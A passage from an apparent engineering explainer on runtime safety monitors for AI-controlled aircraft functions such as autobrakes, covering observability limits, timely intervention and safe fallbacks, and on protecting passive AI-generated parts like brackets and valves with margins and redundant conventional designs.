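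A monitor that enforced C-1 with the same landing logic as the opaque autobrake would have the same flaw. If it also shared the autobrake's sensors, a single soft landing could cause both to fail, and the monitor would offer no protection.

### What a monitor needs in order to work

The monitor must be able to observe the hazard. Wan and colleagues prove that better programming cannot make up for readings that fail to distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one:

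α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of passing an unsafe command, β is the chance of blocking a safe one, and δ measures how different the readings are in the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Suppose the readings just before and just after a soft touchdown have a δ of 0.2. A monitor that wrongly allows reverse thrust in the air at most 1% of the time must block it at least 79% of the time after such a touchdown. Engineers can add a better sensor or find an action that is safe in both situations.

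Some hazards don't appear in the readings because nobody wrote a constraint for them. The autobrake whose pulses crack the landing gear would pass every check on stopping distance. Hobbs and colleagues excluded the lead aircraft's turbulent wake from their monitor's scope, so the monitor could steer the second aircraft into the wake while preventing a collision. They assigned the safety pilot to watch for this.

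The monitor must also intervene early enough. Intervening when the fuel truck is 20 metres away is too late, however accurate the sensors. Other dangers build up through a series of commands that are each harmless. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions. It adds a check on whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its journey, for example without entering a forbidden area or exhausting its remaining budget.

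The monitor also needs a safe fallback, but no single fallback for the autobrake is safe in every situation. Releasing the brakes is safe during take-off but dangerous after landing, and applying them is the reverse. A monitor that cannot detect whether the aircraft is landing or taking off has no safe fallback. It could hand control to the crew, but at 70 m/s the aircraft covers 140 metres in the two seconds a pilot might need to react. Engineers would have to allow for that distance when deciding which runways the aircraft may use.

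### Protection for passive designs

An AI-generated bracket gives no commands, so a monitor has nothing to override. Engineers can instead limit the loads on the bracket or the harm if it breaks. They usually do this with a safety margin. Aircraft structures generally have to withstand 1.5 times the largest load that engineers expect in service. If nobody can explain the bracket's strength, even a larger margin against steady loads may not protect it from vibration or from a crack that grows a little on every flight.

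A second bracket that can hold the hydraulic line on its own is better protection if it has a conventional design, because two copies of the AI-generated bracket could share a hidden weakness and break under the same conditions. Other passive parts need different protection.

| AI-generated part | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket beside a hot brake | Conventional second bracket; heat shield | Holds the line if the first bracket breaks; keeps leaking fluid away from the heat |
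| Hydraulic brake valve | Pressure-relief valve; conventional shut-off valve | Limits the pressure; allows the crew to cut off a valve that sticks open |
| Antenna that carries wheel speeds | Error-detecting code and time stamp on every message | Allows the receiver to reject garbled or late readings |

Some of these protections add a controller. If a pressure sensor and a small computer operate the shut-off valve, the analyst has to draw the computer in the control structure and examine what would make it register the wrong pressure. A spring-loaded relief valve, like a boiler's fusible plug, has no process model, but corrosion can keep it shut, so mechanics still have to inspect it.
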